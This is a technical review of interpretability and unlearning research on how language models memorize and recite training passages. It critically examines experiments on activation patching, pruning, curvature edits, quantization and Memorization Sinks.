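Huang and colleagues used the control and treatment models from their insertion experiments to check whether weights that never trained on a passage can do part of the computation that recites it. This is a more direct test of whether recall has its own mechanisms than disabling components, which can't settle the question. They also ran a separate test on the treatment model alone to find which parts of the prefix each recited token depends on.

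### Which recited tokens depend on the prefix?

If a model looks up a whole passage when it reads the prefix, the internal states it computes from the prefix should affect every token of the continuation. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions, which replace an internal activation with one computed on another input. For each memorized token, the procedure was as follows:

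1. Give the treatment model the prefix and the part of the continuation that comes before the token.
2. Choose one prefix token and one layer. Replace the residual stream there with the state the model computes at the same place when it reads a random sequence from the Pile.
3. Let the model finish its computation, and check whether it still predicts the memorized token.
4. Repeat this for every prefix token and every layer.

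If the prediction changes, the memorized token depended on the state that the researchers replaced, since random text is very unlikely to produce an equivalent one. They summarized the results for the token at position $t$ of the continuation in a dependency score:

$$d_t = 1 - \min_{l \in L} p_l$$

$L$ is the set of all locations, each a single prefix token at a single layer. $p_l$ is the share of replacements at location $l$ after which the model still predicts the memorized token. Suppose the model still predicts that token in only 5% of trials when the state of one name is replaced, but in at least 90% when any other state is replaced. The score is then 0.95. If the model still predicts the token in at least 98% of trials at every location, the score is at most 0.02.

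The paper prints this formula with a maximum in place of the minimum, which must be a mistake, because the score would then be close to 0 whenever at least one location had no effect. The paper also gives the first token of the continuation a score of 1, because the last layer's state at the end of the prefix completely determines that token.

The group ran the test on 50 inserted passages, both ordinary and shuffled, using models trained from the step-80,000 checkpoint of Pythia 160M. Many memorized tokens did not depend on the prefix, and dependence became rarer further into the continuation. Others depended on grammatically related tokens, such as a verb's object on the verb or a closing parenthesis on the opening one. In passages without clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prefix, mainly on its rarer words. The results were similar for 50 passages that Pythia 6.9B had memorized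 in its ordinary training.

Pythia 6.9B can recite the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter novel, which contains both kinds of token. The sentence ends with "thank you very much". According to the Stanford AI Lab, the prediction of "thank" depends on the state of the name "Dursley" at layer 9, but "much" depends only on "very" and "thank". According to the notes Huang and colleagues published with their code, "you" depends only on "thank".

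### Does the general language model fill in the rest?

Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may store information about only some of a passage's tokens and fill in the rest as it would in any text. This is plausible for "you very much", which almost any language model would predict after "thank". They also point out that other researchers have found transformers attending to grammatical structure and rare words in text they had not memorized.

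However, a token can be independent of the prefix and still be memorized. For example, when a model has memorized a phone number, each digit might depend only on the digits just before it, even though no rule of English determines which digit comes next. The model would then store the number as a chain, with each recited token cueing the next. A low dependency score is evidence against the model retrieving the whole passage from the prefix at once, but it does not show that general language ability supplied the token.

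The test can also miss dependencies, because it replaces one state at a time. If either of two names in the prefix is enough to identify a passage, replacing only one may not change the prediction. The Harry Potter sentence probably has this redundancy. Pythia 6.9B still recited the ending when the researchers changed "Privet Drive" to "Oak Street", and also when they kept the street but replaced "Dursley" with "Slytherin".

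A better test of the gap-filling idea would give the control model the same text and check whether it predicts the tokens that do not depend on the prefix. Huang and colleagues measured how many memorized tokens the control model can predict overall, but did not report separate figures for tokens with high and low dependency scores.

### Abstract states or particular words?

Among tokens that did depend on the prefix, most depended on states in the middle layers. In the 160M model, which has 12 layers, such a token still had about one dependency on average at layer 4. Huang and colleagues infer that what triggers recall is an abstract state, such as "characters related to Harry Potter", and not a specific string of tokens. (*Guess or Recall?* gives a different summary of this experiment, according to which representations in the lower layers encode the influential tokens of the continuation.)

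A dependency at layer 4 shows that later layers use information from that position after four or five layers of processing, but not what that information is. The residual stream there can still carry the token's identity, so the later layers might be using nothing more abstract than the fact that the word was "Dursley".

Rewording the prompt is a more direct test of abstraction. Huang and colleagues report that replacing words with similar ones was more likely to preserve recall than replacing them with random ones, though they give no rates. They published ten altered versions of the Harry Potter prompt that still triggered recall, and all ten keep either "Dursley" or "Privet Drive". These examples therefore fit a simpler explanation, that either distinctive name can trigger recall.

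The failures are also hard to explain by meaning. Changing "proud" to "glad" stopped recall even with both names in place, but other versions with "pleased to declare" or "delighted to assert" worked. With the surname "Weasley", the prompt worked when the family was "residing at four Privet Drive" but failed when they were "of number four, Privet Drive". It seems clear that recall does not require one exact string, but the evidence that it depends on meaning is weaker.

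The paper is also inconsistent about how often the passages appeared in training for this experiment. It says the researchers inserted each passage once every 10 million examples and took the models from the earlier comparison of checkpoints. But that comparison used rates of one in 50,000 and one in 10,000, and its runs lasted only 1 or 2 million examples. At one in 10 million, most passages would never have appeared. The figure is probably a misprint for one in 10,000, the rate in the cross-model experiment.

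### Moving activations into the control model

In the cross-model experiment, Huang and colleagues gave the treatment and control models the same prefix. They copied activations from the treatment model into the same places in the control model, which then finished the computation. If the control model produced the memorized token, weights that were never trained on the passage must have done part of the computation.

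Copying activations between two networks usually makes no sense because each network represents information in its own way, but these two models had started from the same checkpoint and trained on almost identical data, so their representations were likely to be compatible. To check this, the group copied the treatment model's last-layer residual stream into the control model, which then produced the memorized next token in 85% of cases. The control model still used its own weights to turn the final state into a prediction, and small differences in those weights presumably account for the other 15%.

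The experiment used the 160M model from step 80,000, with passages inserted every 10,000 examples. It covered 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized passages, including shuffled ones. The control model could already predict about 25% of these tokens, which the researchers left out of the rest of the analysis.

That 25% is the most direct estimate of how much of a memorized passage a model can produce without having memorized it. It is an average over ordinary and shuffled text, so the share for ordinary passages is probably higher. If a third of the tokens had come from shuffled passages and the control model had predicted none of those, it would have predicted about 37% of the others. Producing the tokens that the control model missed requires some information about the passage, although general ability can still reduce the amount needed by ruling out most alternatives.

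### Three places to intervene

To find out which layers the control model could run with its own weights, the group intervened on the MLP and the attention of each layer separately. For the MLP, they compared three interventions:

| Intervention | Copied from the treatment model | How the control model gets the MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Incoming residual stream and attention output | Its own MLP, applied to its own input |
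| In | The same, plus the input to the MLP | Its own MLP, applied to the treatment model's input |
| Out | The same, plus the output of the MLP | Copied from the treatment model |

For each intervention, they measured how often the control model's next $n$ tokens matched the memorized ones. They combined the three success rates for layer $i$ into a ratio:

$$R_{i,n} = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

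Suppose, hypothetically, that the success rates are 10% for "none", 40% for "in" and 60% for "out". Copying the treatment model's MLP output raises success by 50 percentage points. Giving the control model's MLP the right input, while keeping its own weights, raises success by 30 points, so $R$ is 30/50, or 0.6. A value of 1 would mean that the control model's MLP is as effective as the treatment model's at producing the memorized token, and 0 would mean that it contributes nothing toward that token.

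Huang and colleagues also caution that the ratio is meaningful only if the component has a clear effect. With success rates of 58%, 59% and 60%, $R$ would be 0.5, but each one-point difference would represent only about 15 of the roughly 1,500 tokens analyzed.

For the next token, $R$ was above 50% in most MLP and attention layers, but only around 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4. The group concludes that these four components probably store memorized information, which agrees with other evidence that lower layers are important for recall.

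### Why did success stop after a few tokens?

The control model could often produce one or two memorized tokens after an intervention, but its success rate fell almost to zero by the fourth token. Huang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the memorized information is spread over many tokens rather than encoded in the prefix.

Part of the decline follows from the experiment's design. The researchers copied activations only at the prefix positions. Once the control model had produced a memorized token, it had to process that token with its own weights, and it could use the copied activations only through attention in later layers. No attention follows the last layer, so activations copied there can determine the control model's next token but cannot help with the one after that.

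Interventions in lower layers leave more attention layers that can read the copied states, so the low success rates there are more informative. They suggest that the copied prefix states do not contain a complete copy of the continuation that the control model can read out. Also copying activations at each new token would show how long the control model can continue while it keeps receiving the treatment model's signal.

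### What does a high ratio show?

The control and treatment models received the same prefix, so when only the treatment model produced the memorized token, the difference must have come from weights that changed during its training on the inserted passages. These weights produce some signal that favors the memorized token. The experiment shows that most layers of the control model can process that signal once it is present, but it does not show that they could have produced it.

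We would also expect a high ratio from any component that changed little. If an MLP had identical weights in both models, it would give the same output for the same input, and $R$ would be exactly 1. The two models shared 80,000 training steps and then diverged over at most 2 million short examples, so most of their weights were probably still very similar. $R$ therefore measures how much a component had to change to contribute to recall.

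This limits what we can conclude from the result about the main dispute. If a model kept a separate table of corrections for memorized passages in a few low layers, the general layers above would turn those corrections into a prediction. $R$ would then be low in the layers that contain the table and high elsewhere, which is roughly what Huang and colleagues found. Their results are strong evidence against a separate pathway for memorized text that runs all the way from prefix to output, but much weaker evidence against a separate store.

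The size of $R$ in the other layers could help distinguish the two possibilities. If only a few low layers held the memory, $R$ should be close to 1 everywhere else. Values nearer 0.5 would mean that many layers had changed in ways that help recall, so the memory was widely distributed. But the models' weights would also diverge for reasons unrelated to recall, which could lower $R$ in any layer, so the experiment needs a baseline, such as the ratio for ordinary text on which the two models make different predictions.

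### How general are the control model's computations?

The control model had never seen the inserted passages, but it had memorized other text, since Pythia could already recite many passages by step 80,000. If Pythia had developed a mechanism used for all memorized text and nothing else, the control model would have had it too, and could have used it to process the treatment model's signal.

This possibility is more serious if, as Huang and colleagues suggest, models gradually learn a general way to store arbitrary strings. That ability would count as a general language computation in the sense that the model did not learn it from the passage being recalled, but it would differ from predicting ordinary prose. A control model trained only on text without repeated passages would help separate the two, since it would have had much less opportunity to learn to recite.

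The experiment also covered a single checkpoint of a small model. The group repeated the prefix test, but not the cross-model test, on Pythia 6.9B. Biderman, Khan and colleagues note that most research on circuits likewise does not show whether a circuit found in one model exists in a larger model, in a model trained from a different random starting point, or at another stage of training. However, they cite one study that found high-level mechanisms to be consistent across checkpoints and model sizes.

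The experiment also repeated passages unusually often. A passage inserted once every 10,000 examples, each 256 tokens long, appears about once every 2.6 million tokens. The median passage that Pythia 160M memorized in its ordinary training appeared about once every 51 million tokens. Memories that form gradually, over a whole training run, might change the network differently.

Finally, the reported ratios combine ordinary and shuffled passages. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that memorized text becomes entangled with general language abilities when it resembles natural language. If entanglement depends on the kind of text, $R$ should be higher for ordinary passages than for shuffled ones, and averaging them would hide the difference.

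### Recall with frozen attention weights

Huang and colleagues also tested which weights have to change for a model to memorize a passage. They trained three copies of the same 160M checkpoint, letting only the MLP weights change in one, only the attention weights in another, and all weights in the third. The MLPs contain 35% of the model's weights and the attention heads 17%. Most of the rest are in the embeddings and the output layer.

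| Weights that could change | Passage every 50,000 examples | Passage every 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs only | No verbatim recall | About 40 tokens |
| Attention only | No verbatim recall | Not enough, according to the paper |
| All | Some recall | About 50 tokens |

When passages were repeated often, the model with frozen attention weights recited about 80% as many tokens as the fully trainable one, so recitation could rely largely on attention heads that had never trained on the passages. This is more convincing evidence than a high $R$, because the attention weights were exactly those of the original checkpoint and the model still recited long stretches on its own.

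However, attention patterns can change even when a head's weights are frozen, because they also depend on the states the head receives. MLPs in lower layers could learn to change those states, which would shift the head's attention to different tokens. Comparing attention patterns before and after training would show whether this happened.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the MLPs are strictly necessary for memorization. However, the attention-only model had half as many trainable weights as the MLP-only model, which may have put it at a disadvantage. It probably didn't run out of space, since its trainable weights, 17% of 160 million, could hold nearly 100 million bits by Morris and colleagues' estimate. But having fewer trainable weights could still slow learning.

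The experiment shows what a model can do when its attention weights are frozen. The low ratios for attention in layers 1 and 4 suggest that these weights do change in an ordinary run. Those changes also seem to matter more when a passage is less frequent, because the MLP-only model memorized nothing verbatim at the lower rate. That rate is closer to the natural frequency of the text Pythia memorizes, so freezing attention might hinder recall more in real pretraining than the 80% figure suggests.

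### Do memorized wrong answers use a model's reasoning?

Models that memorize wrong answers provide further evidence that memorization can build on general computations. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks and gave a small share of the training examples incorrect answers. One task was adding four-digit numbers, and the other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require the model to combine two facts from its training data.

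In the addition task, 5% of the 40,000 training examples had a wrong answer that differed from the correct one in every digit. The model therefore could not get any digit of the wrong answer by adding correctly. After about 600 passes over the data, it reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still solved nearly all new sums.

The researchers then checked which first digit of the answer each layer favored, using the method that Chen and colleagues applied to recited text. For sums with a memorized wrong answer, the third of the four layers gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. The last layer gave the memorized digit nearly every time. The model still computed the correct answer, then overrode it with the memorized one. The researchers saw the same two stages in a much larger network, with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on the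 addition task.

This alone does not show that memorization uses the calculation. The model needs to add correctly for the other 95% of sums, so it may perform the calculation every time, whether or not the result is useful. The two-fact questions allowed a better test. The model must first identify Adam's mentor to answer the question about Adam by reasoning, but it could in principle recall a memorized wrong answer without this step.

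To remove information about the mentor from the model's internal states, Du and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the mentor, deleted the directions the classifiers used, and repeated this until the classifiers' accuracy fell below 10%. As controls, they deleted a random direction or the average direction for all mentors. Removing the mentor's identity substantially reduced recall of the memorized wrong answers, especially when it was removed in layer 2, but it harmed the model's answers to new questions more. The model apparently used the mentor's identity as one of several cues for the memorized answer, even though it did not need this cue.

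### Can shared computations still be separated?

Du and colleagues also examined how individual neurons in the addition model changed. One neuron was active mainly for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave 6108 instead of the correct 7564 as the answer to 3536 + 4028. The neuron's activation for this sum fell from 2.07 before the model memorized the wrong answer to 0.18 afterwards, while its overall pattern for other sums remained similar but noisier. The group calls such exceptions "outlier heuristics". The model had memorized the answer through small adjustments to neurons it also used for addition.

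These adjustments were easy to reverse. When the researchers replaced the final model's MLP activations with those from a checkpoint saved before memorization, recall of the wrong answers dropped sharply, while accuracy on new sums rose to 100%. Recall and reasoning used many of the same neurons, but the changes that enabled recall could be separated from those that enabled addition. Overlap between two mechanisms therefore does not mean that removing one must damage the other.

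*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) claims that memorization and generalization have separable neural pathways, and reports that changing the activations of selected neurons can steer a model toward one behavior or the other. But a few neurons could determine which of two outputs a model produces even if the computations leading to both were mostly shared. The paper also acknowledges that its tasks do not represent the full range of language tasks.

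The addition results may not apply directly to verbatim memorization. A wrong sum, like the wrong labels in Dankers and Titov's study, goes against what the model has learned in general, while a memorized passage mostly agrees with it. Recalling a passage should therefore rely on general computations at least as much as recalling a wrong sum does. However, the first token of an answer in Du and colleagues' study largely decided the rest, whereas a long passage requires many separate pieces of information. Their model could also add perfectly before it memorized any exceptions, but Pythia was still learning English the whole time it was memorizing passages.

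A comparable test on text could use the models of Huang and colleagues, who copied activations only from the treatment model into the control model. Copying them in the other direction, one component at a time, would show whether the control model's activations can stop the treatment model from reciting a passage without making it worse at predicting other text.

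## Can recall be removed without damaging the model?

Removing recall should damage a model that recalls passages largely by ordinary prediction, but it need not damage one that looks them up. Trying to remove recall is therefore a test of the two views, though a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A clean removal shows that recall and general ability can be separated, even if they share some computations, as they did in Du and colleagues' addition experiments. A failed removal may only mean that the method was poor. It is also hard to check that a removal was clean, because this requires showing both that the model has really lost the passage and that it has kept its abilities.

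### Altered prompts can bring a passage back

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Huang and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on GPT-Neo 125M. Gradient ascent trains the model further to raise its loss on a passage. Sparse fine-tuning, which Stoehr and colleagues used, does the same but changes only 0.1% of the weights. Neuron pruning learns which neurons a passage depends on and disables 0.1% of all neurons.

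Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation, which the original model could recite in full. After unlearning, the group tried two kinds of altered prefixes, about 1,000 in total per passage. Position changes either added up to 20 tokens of the continuation to the prefix or cut tokens from the start of the prefix. Word changes replaced one word with a similar one suggested by ChatGPT. The table gives the average number of tokens the model recited before its first error, using the best altered prefix of each kind for each passage.

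| Unlearning method | Original prefix | Position changes | Word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

These averages exaggerate the effect because they compare the best of many altered prefixes with a single original one. Some gain would occur by luck even for a passage the model had never seen, but luck cannot explain complete recitations. With gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the model could still recite 22% of passages in full from the original prefix, and 56% from the best altered one. Prefixes that include the start of the continuation are an especially useful test because they would still trigger recall if a method had only made the passage's first few words unlikely.

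Neuron pruning resisted the altered prefixes better, but the pruned model often responded to them with repetitive text. Its accuracy fell by 25 percentage points on the sequences targeted for removal and by 9 on sequences it should have kept. If these figures measure the share of correct tokens, the model could still predict about three quarters of a removed passage, even though it reproduced only about four tokens before its first error.

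All three methods therefore suppressed passages without fully erasing them. This fits the view that recall is entangled with general ability, but we would also expect it from methods that target one prompt and stop when that prompt no longer produces the passage.

### Removing directions that few texts use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) presents a different approach, which does not target particular passages. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier research had found high curvature around individual memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues argue that the curvature associated with memorization is low when averaged over many texts, because each memorized passage is sensitive to different directions.

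Suppose that moving the weights slightly in one direction raises the loss on each of 1,000 texts by 0.1. Moving them in another direction raises the loss on one memorized passage by 5 and leaves the other 999 texts unchanged. The second direction matters far more to that passage, but its average effect across all the texts is only 0.005, a twentieth of the first direction's. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove many memorized passages and do little harm to abilities that most texts use.

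Measuring the curvature of every direction exactly is impractical in a large model, so the group used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. At each weight matrix $W$ to be edited, record the activations that enter it and the gradients of the loss at its output.
2. Find the main directions of variation in the activations, $v_j$, and in the gradients, $u_i$. Their strengths are $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$.
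3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, each of which reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

4. Estimate the curvature of each component as $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The group edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B. The procedure does not require a list of passages to remove, but the group used memorized passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

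The curvature edit reduced exact recitation of 48 tokens from 99.9% to 3.4% on memorized passages that had not been used for these choices. Only 8.8% of the outputs were within an edit distance of a quarter of the passage's length, so most failures were not near misses. On famous historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to disable, did nearly as well on the first set (6.0%), but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature edit thus generalized much better to a different kind of memorized text.

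### What did the curvature edit cost?

The edit raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.04 to 22.84. The unedited 1B model from the same family had a perplexity of 23.19, so by this measure the edit cost the 7B model most of its advantage over a model a seventh of its size. The damage was also very uneven, as these scores show:

| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
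|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied (OpenBookQA) | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Trivia questions with a source article (TriviaQA) | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| The same kind of trivia without a source | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Other factual questions without a source (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |

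The edited model could still reason about information in the prompt, but it was much worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic. In one word problem, it produced the same chain of reasoning as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Recall declined most for rare kinds of fact. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed little.

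BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, to 23.59, but preserved far more factual knowledge and arithmetic. Perplexity can miss this kind of damage because it averages over all tokens, and few of them depend on any one fact or calculation. If 1% of tokens depended on rare facts and the model's probability for each of these fell from 50% to 5%, perplexity would rise by only about 2%. Perplexity also did not reveal that, after the BalancedSubnet edit, the model often just repeated the word "measure" when given the start of a memorized passage.

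"General ability" is too broad a term for this dispute, because verbatim recall in OLMo-2 seems to share weight directions with factual recall and arithmetic, but much less with reasoning from supplied information. The overlap with factual recall is unsurprising, since rare facts, like memorized passages, are information that few texts use. The overlap with arithmetic is harder to interpret. The model might have memorized individual sums, or it might calculate them with precise but specialized mechanisms, and Merullo and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their results.

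The separation is also only partial, because both kinds of text activated both sets of directions. At the input to one MLP, the least curved half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, and the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

Merullo and colleagues also tested the position changes from Huang and colleagues' stress tests. The average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens with the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 with BalancedSubnet. They note that these increases are smaller than those for the older methods, which is encouraging, but the match still doubled with both methods. They did not test word changes, and they do not claim to have erased the passages, which they think might resurface after further training.

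### Setting a few thousand weights to zero

Eichin and colleagues removed far less of the network. They selected the non-embedding weights that had helped most to lower the loss on their 64 memorized passages during training, set them to zero in the finished model, and tested whether it could still recite the passages.

In Pythia 1B, zeroing just 0.002% of the remaining weights, about 16,000, stopped nearly all exact recitation. For the smaller interventions, loss on control passages rose by less than 0.1, equivalent to a perplexity increase of up to about 10%. Rankings based only on checkpoints up to step 2,000 also worked, but the group then had to zero ten times as many weights. The group found a similarly effective range for every model it tested up to 2.8B.

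This is the most striking evidence that a small change can switch recall off, but the group tested the change on the same 64 passages they had used to choose the weights. Testing it on other memorized passages would help explain what these weights do. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, 16,000 weights could hold nearly 60,000 bits. The 64 continuations contain about 2,000 tokens, which would need only about 6,000 bits at 3 bits per token, so the weights could in principle store these passages, but not the roughly one million sequences that a model of this size can recite. If zeroing the weights also stopped the model from reciting other memorized passages, they would have to belong to a mechanism that many passages share, such as the attention head that the group found in layer 0. If it did not, they might hold information specific to the 64.

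Counting only complete recitations could hide a lot of remaining memory, as in the group's test of single attention heads. If each token independently had a 12% chance of error, that would be enough to cut exact recitation to about 1 passage in 60.

Eichin and colleagues' check for damage is also narrow. Their control passages are 64 short stretches of mostly ordinary English, which would reveal a general loss of fluency but probably not a loss of rare facts, arithmetic or coding skill. They acknowledge that the effects on other predictions remain unclear.

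### Pruning more than half of the attention heads

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) looked for attention heads that a model did not need for ordinary text, without considering memorized passages. They then tested whether removing those heads reduced recall.

The researchers gave each head a switch and kept all the model's weights fixed. Over 1,000 training steps, an algorithm adjusted the switches to turn off as many heads as possible, with a penalty if the loss rose above the full model's. This step used text from WikiText-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles that Tirumala and colleagues had used. The researchers then measured perplexity on a separate part of WikiText-103 and counted how many known memorized passages each model could still reproduce, prompting it with 32 tokens and checking the next 32.

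| Model | Heads left | WikiText perplexity | Passages recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 471 of 1,200 | 10.08 → 9.16 | 5,540 → 473 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 628 of 1,024 | 7.56 → 7.32 | 20,000 → 2,875 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 650 of 1,024 | 6.90 → 6.73 | 20,000 → 3,500 |

The models lost most of their recall and got better at predicting text, but the improvement probably reflects adaptation to Wikipedia, because choosing which heads to keep is a form of training and WikiText was the training data. The results are therefore weaker evidence against strong entanglement than they first appear. The researchers repeated the experiment with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and again reported performance only on the benchmark used to choose the heads. They could have checked whether the pruned models kept their broader abilities by simply testing the WikiText models on LAMBADA and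 the LAMBADA models on WikiText. The researchers say that the two benchmarks may not reflect abilities such as recalling facts or using long contexts.

The baseline for the Pythia counts is also suspicious. The unpruned models are reported to recite all 20,000 passages, but these came from the public list of memorized sequences, and Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of that list. The researchers who pruned the models may have kept only passages that passed a retest, or they may have taken the baseline from the list without checking it. If they did not check it, some of the drop would not be due to pruning, though 10–20% is too little to explain a fall of more than 80%.

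To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also removed the same number at random and averaged the results over five attempts. Random pruning raised GPT-2-XL's WikiText perplexity to 146.82, so the model cannot lose just any 729 heads without severe damage. However, the memorization counts contain an anomaly. The randomly pruned GPT-2-XL recited 140, 330 and 910 passages in tests with 16, 32 and 50 tokens when it had 471 heads left, and exactly the same numbers in the LAMBADA experiment, which left 642. Averages over different random selections would hardly ever agree so closely, and we would expect the model to recite more with more heads, as the Pythia models did. Pythia 2.8B, for example, recited 4,326 passages with 628 heads left and 7,326 with 775.

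The most likely explanation is that someone copied one row of results into the other table by mistake, but the paper does not comment on it. The error would not affect the fall from 5,540 to 473, which comes from the targeted pruning, but it means we cannot use GPT-2-XL to compare how much recall targeted and random pruning remove. In the WikiText experiment on Pythia 2.8B, targeted pruning left fewer passages than random pruning with 16 and 32 tokens (2,875 against 4,326 with 32), but slightly more with 50 (4,770 against 4,661). Targeted pruning harmed prediction much less than random pruning did, but it was not consistently better at removing recall.

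### Did the pruned models lose the passages?

Several of the paper's results suggest that the pruned models still held much of the memorized text. After pruning, GPT-2-XL could recite 6% of its memorized passages when given a 16-token prefix and 9% with a 32-token prefix, but 23% with a 50-token prefix, even though it also had to produce a longer continuation. The comparison is inexact because the sets of passages differ somewhat, but the longer prefix apparently gave the model enough extra information to recover some passages.

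The researchers also measured the margin between a model's highest and second-highest scores for the next token. A larger margin means a more confident prediction. In Pythia 2.8B, pruning reduced the average margin on memorized passages from 8.79 to 3.60, which was still about twice the pruned model's margin of 1.86 on other passages. GPT-2-XL showed a similar pattern. The researchers did not match the two groups of passages for predictability, so some of this difference may come from memorized text being easier to predict.

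They suggest that many heads jointly push the model toward a memorized continuation, so removing some of them weakens the signal. In the full models, heads placed more than 95% of their attention on a single token 1.4 to 1.8 times as often for memorized text as for other text. Pruning reduced this ratio to between 1.2 and 1.3. They describe this evidence as correlational, but a weaker signal would explain why the pruned models recited memorized text exactly much less often but still favored it.

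### Storing the weights less precisely

Engineers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values before scaling, so nearly every weight changes slightly. Unlike the other interventions, quantization does not target recall or protect general ability, so it can show which of the two is more fragile.

*Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) tested three Pythia models on sequences from the public list. Storing the weights in eight bits had little effect. The table shows the results for NF4, a common four-bit format.

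| Model | Recited at full or half precision | Recited at four bits | Share surviving | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 75.6% | 29.4% | 39% | 41% |
| 410M | 83.4% | 22.8% | 27% | 73% |
| 1B | 83.0% | 59.6% | 72% | 4% |

Here too, around a fifth of the listed sequences failed before any intervention, which supports Eichin and colleagues' observation.

Sasi concludes that quantization erodes memorization faster than capability, based on a measure called selectivity:

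$$s = \frac{\log m}{\log c}$$

The share of recitation that survives is $m$, and $c$ is the old perplexity divided by the new one. A selectivity above 1 means that recitation has fallen proportionally more than $c$. For the 1B model, $m$ is 0.718 and $c$ is 0.959, so selectivity is about 8.

However, this measure compares an all-or-nothing score over 32 tokens with an average per token. If quantization caused an error in 1% of tokens, a model would fail to recite about 28% of 32-token passages, which is the drop seen in the 1B model. If quantization instead reduced the probability of every token, memorized or not, by the same factor $c$, the probability of a whole continuation would fall by a factor of $c^{32}$. Applied to those probabilities, the formula would give a selectivity of 32. A selectivity above 1 is therefore not evidence that memories are more fragile than other knowledge. It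 would be fairer to compare the rise in loss on memorized passages with the rise on other text.

Across the eight combinations of model and four-bit format in Sasi's experiments, the more perplexity rose, the smaller the share of recitation that survived, with one exception where the perplexity figures are nearly equal. We would expect this if recall depended on general computations, but changing every weight at once would probably damage both recall and general ability even if they were separate.

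The practical conclusion, that quantization cannot be relied on to protect private training data, is sounder, because the 1B model still recited most of the passages after quantization. Sasi argues that the much larger deployed models would retain even more, but this is an extrapolation. The largest model tested was 1B, and the share of passages that survived fell from 160M to 410M before rising at 1B. The 410M model also suffered far more general damage than the other two, so the differences in survival may reflect how well each model tolerated quantization more than its size.

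### Keeping memorized text apart during training

All of these methods try to separate recall from general ability after training. Ghosal and colleagues argue that this is too late, because standard training tends to store natural passages in the parts of the network that handle language in general.

Researchers trained a small model on simple children's stories, of which 100 appeared 128 times each and 20,000 appeared once. In a second version of the training data, the repeated stories ended in random tokens. They used two localization methods to find and disable the neurons responsible for the repeated text. Removing the natural stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than removing the random tokens did. With one of the methods, the random tokens were easy to remove but the natural stories were not.

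They also studied a simplified network with two linear layers that could memorize a passage either by adjusting features it already used for general text or by using a separate set. They prove that, under their assumptions, training does not reach the separate solution. This is because gradient descent tends to favor solutions with small weights, and reusing existing features requires less new weight.

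The result of the experiment on stories has another possible explanation. Repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 stories that the model processed (39%), and a model trained without the repetitions predicted new stories less well. The original model had learned some of its general ability from the repeated stories, so removing everything it learned from them would damage that ability. A model learns nothing about stories from random tokens, so removing them would not cause this damage. Private passages make up a far smaller share of a real training corpus, so removing them might do less damage.

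To prevent entanglement, Ghosal and colleagues first tried letting repeated text change only one set of neurons, the memorization neurons, and all other text change only the rest. The resulting model predicted new text worse than a normal one, and disabling the memorization neurons made its predictions even worse. The two sets had come to depend on each other during training, even though they were trained on different text.

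Their more successful method, called Memorization Sinks, divides the neurons in each MLP differently. In the small model, 70% are shared by all text and 30% are "sinks". Each training sequence has an identifier that activates the same 30% of the sinks whenever that sequence recurs. After training, the engineer disables all the sinks.

The method relies on the shared neurons forgetting what they memorize about a passage as training on other texts interferes with it. The passage's sinks are inactive most of the time, so they keep more of what they learn. Once they predict the passage well, its loss is low and the shared neurons have little left to learn from it. The shared neurons also do not come to depend on any particular sink, because the set of active sinks keeps changing.

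With the sinks disabled, the small model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. The group then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text, with some repeated stories. Disabling the sinks closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, and the models performed at least as well on new stories as a model trained without the repetitions.

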